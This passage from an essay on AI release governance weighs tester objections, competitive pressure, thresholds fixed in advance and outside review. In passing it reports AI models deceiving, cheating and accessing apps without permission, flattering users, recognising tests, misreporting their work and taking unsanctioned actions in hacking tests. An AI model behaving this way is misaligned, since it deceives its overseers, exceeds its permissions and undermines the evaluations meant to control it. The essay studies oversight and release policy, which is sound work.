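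The GPT-4o testers' unease looks damning for the same reason. Suppose that 5% of a company's updates are seriously flawed, and that its expert testers object to 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the harmless ones. In 100 updates, they will object to four of the five flawed ones and 19 of the 95 harmless ones. So when testers say that an update feels off, there is only a 17% chance (4 out of 23) that it is seriously flawed, and a manager who launches it anyway will usually do no serious harm.

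This doesn't excuse the launch. If the company held back every update that testers objected to for a week of further tests, it would lose about five weeks on harmless updates for each bad launch it prevented. That delay is worthwhile if a bad launch sends millions of people flattery about their medication. But the calculation depends on how often testers object to harmless updates, and outsiders hear only about the warnings that came true.

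Quiet successes are also missing from the record. A company that finds and fixes a problem before launch has nothing to announce, and one that drops a product may prefer not to explain why. Even the GPT-6.1 cancellation was first reported by a newspaper and only then confirmed by OpenAI. Three bad launches and one cancellation are therefore very weak evidence of how often AI companies listen to their testers, though they are much better evidence of how warnings get lost.

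### Who can afford to wait

Microsoft and Google announced their chatbots a day apart, only two months after ChatGPT appeared. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Under such pressure, a reviewer who asks for another month is asking the company to give its rival a month's lead, without being able to prove that anything bad will happen otherwise.

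OpenAI was in an easier position in September 2026. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before it cancelled GPT-6.1, so its customers already had a new flagship. Holding back a model was also unusually respectable at the time. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had joined calls that month for slower development, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Still, OpenAI gave up the chance to announce the model at its developer conference that week, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

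Companies can reasonably argue that if a careful company delays a launch, people may use a careless rival's product instead. This argument is stronger against a delay of a year than one of two weeks, and most of the tests that Bing, Bard and GPT-4o needed would have fitted into two weeks. But customers notice even short delays. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to vetted organisations before everyone else, users complained and Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

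### Thresholds fixed in advance

One proposal is to decide before testing what result would stop the launch. People at the company can then debate that threshold before they know whom it would hurt.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, names levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each one requires. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on GPT-6 Astra because its hacking ability might reach the "critical" level. The framework required the company to have the right safeguards before it continued. OpenAI released the model 27 days later but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

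So a threshold set in advance can change a launch, even for an expensive product in a competitive market. This threshold measured what the model could do, but a company could set similar ones for what users do. For example, before launching an agent that sends email, it could require that at least 90% of naive participants catch a planted email addressed to the wrong person.

Any such number is arbitrary, as is the 85% for child-resistant packaging, but that rule has still kept badly designed caps off the market. A more serious problem is that a company can keep trying until it passes. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5% of the time, a company that submits ten unsafe versions has a 40% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The company should therefore count its failed attempts and confirm any pass with new tasks and new participants. Models may also recognise a test,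 and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Google considered accepting 80% for fairness once it was trying to catch up with a rival. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, but it weakens the threshold when competitive pressure is greatest.

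A threshold can't catch a problem that nobody has thought to measure. The GPT-4o update would have passed any set of thresholds that left out flattery. A company also needs a rule for doubts that testers can't explain, such as a week of extra testing whenever two experienced testers ask for it.

### Outside review

Outside reviewers are not under pressure to meet a launch date. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 but said such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for government-led regulation with enforceable limits. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would let a carmaker sell.

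The comparison is right about the duty but makes the decision sound easier than it is. Engineers agree on how to test brakes and how far a car may travel before it stops, but there is no such agreement on how often an agent may misreport its work. A government reviewer would therefore face much the same uncertainty as the company, probably with less knowledge of the model. Review also takes time, and companies may be reluctant to share an unreleased product. Barez also worries that AI companies could capture the regulation and use it for their benefit.

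A reviewer without power may change little. The board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft learned of Bing's strange behaviour and did not stop the launch. Britain's AI Security Institute has made many findings, including 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), but the institute can't forbid a release. A reviewer with too much power and no duty to explain its decisions causes other problems, as the American order against Fable 5 showed.

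For review to work, the reviewer would need to see the raw test results before launch, respond within a fixed number of days, and give written reasons for any demand to wait. Companies could help by recording each serious objection from their own testers, who overruled it, and why. The reviewer could then count both the objections that were followed by a scandal and those that weren't, and work out which testers' doubts justify a delay.
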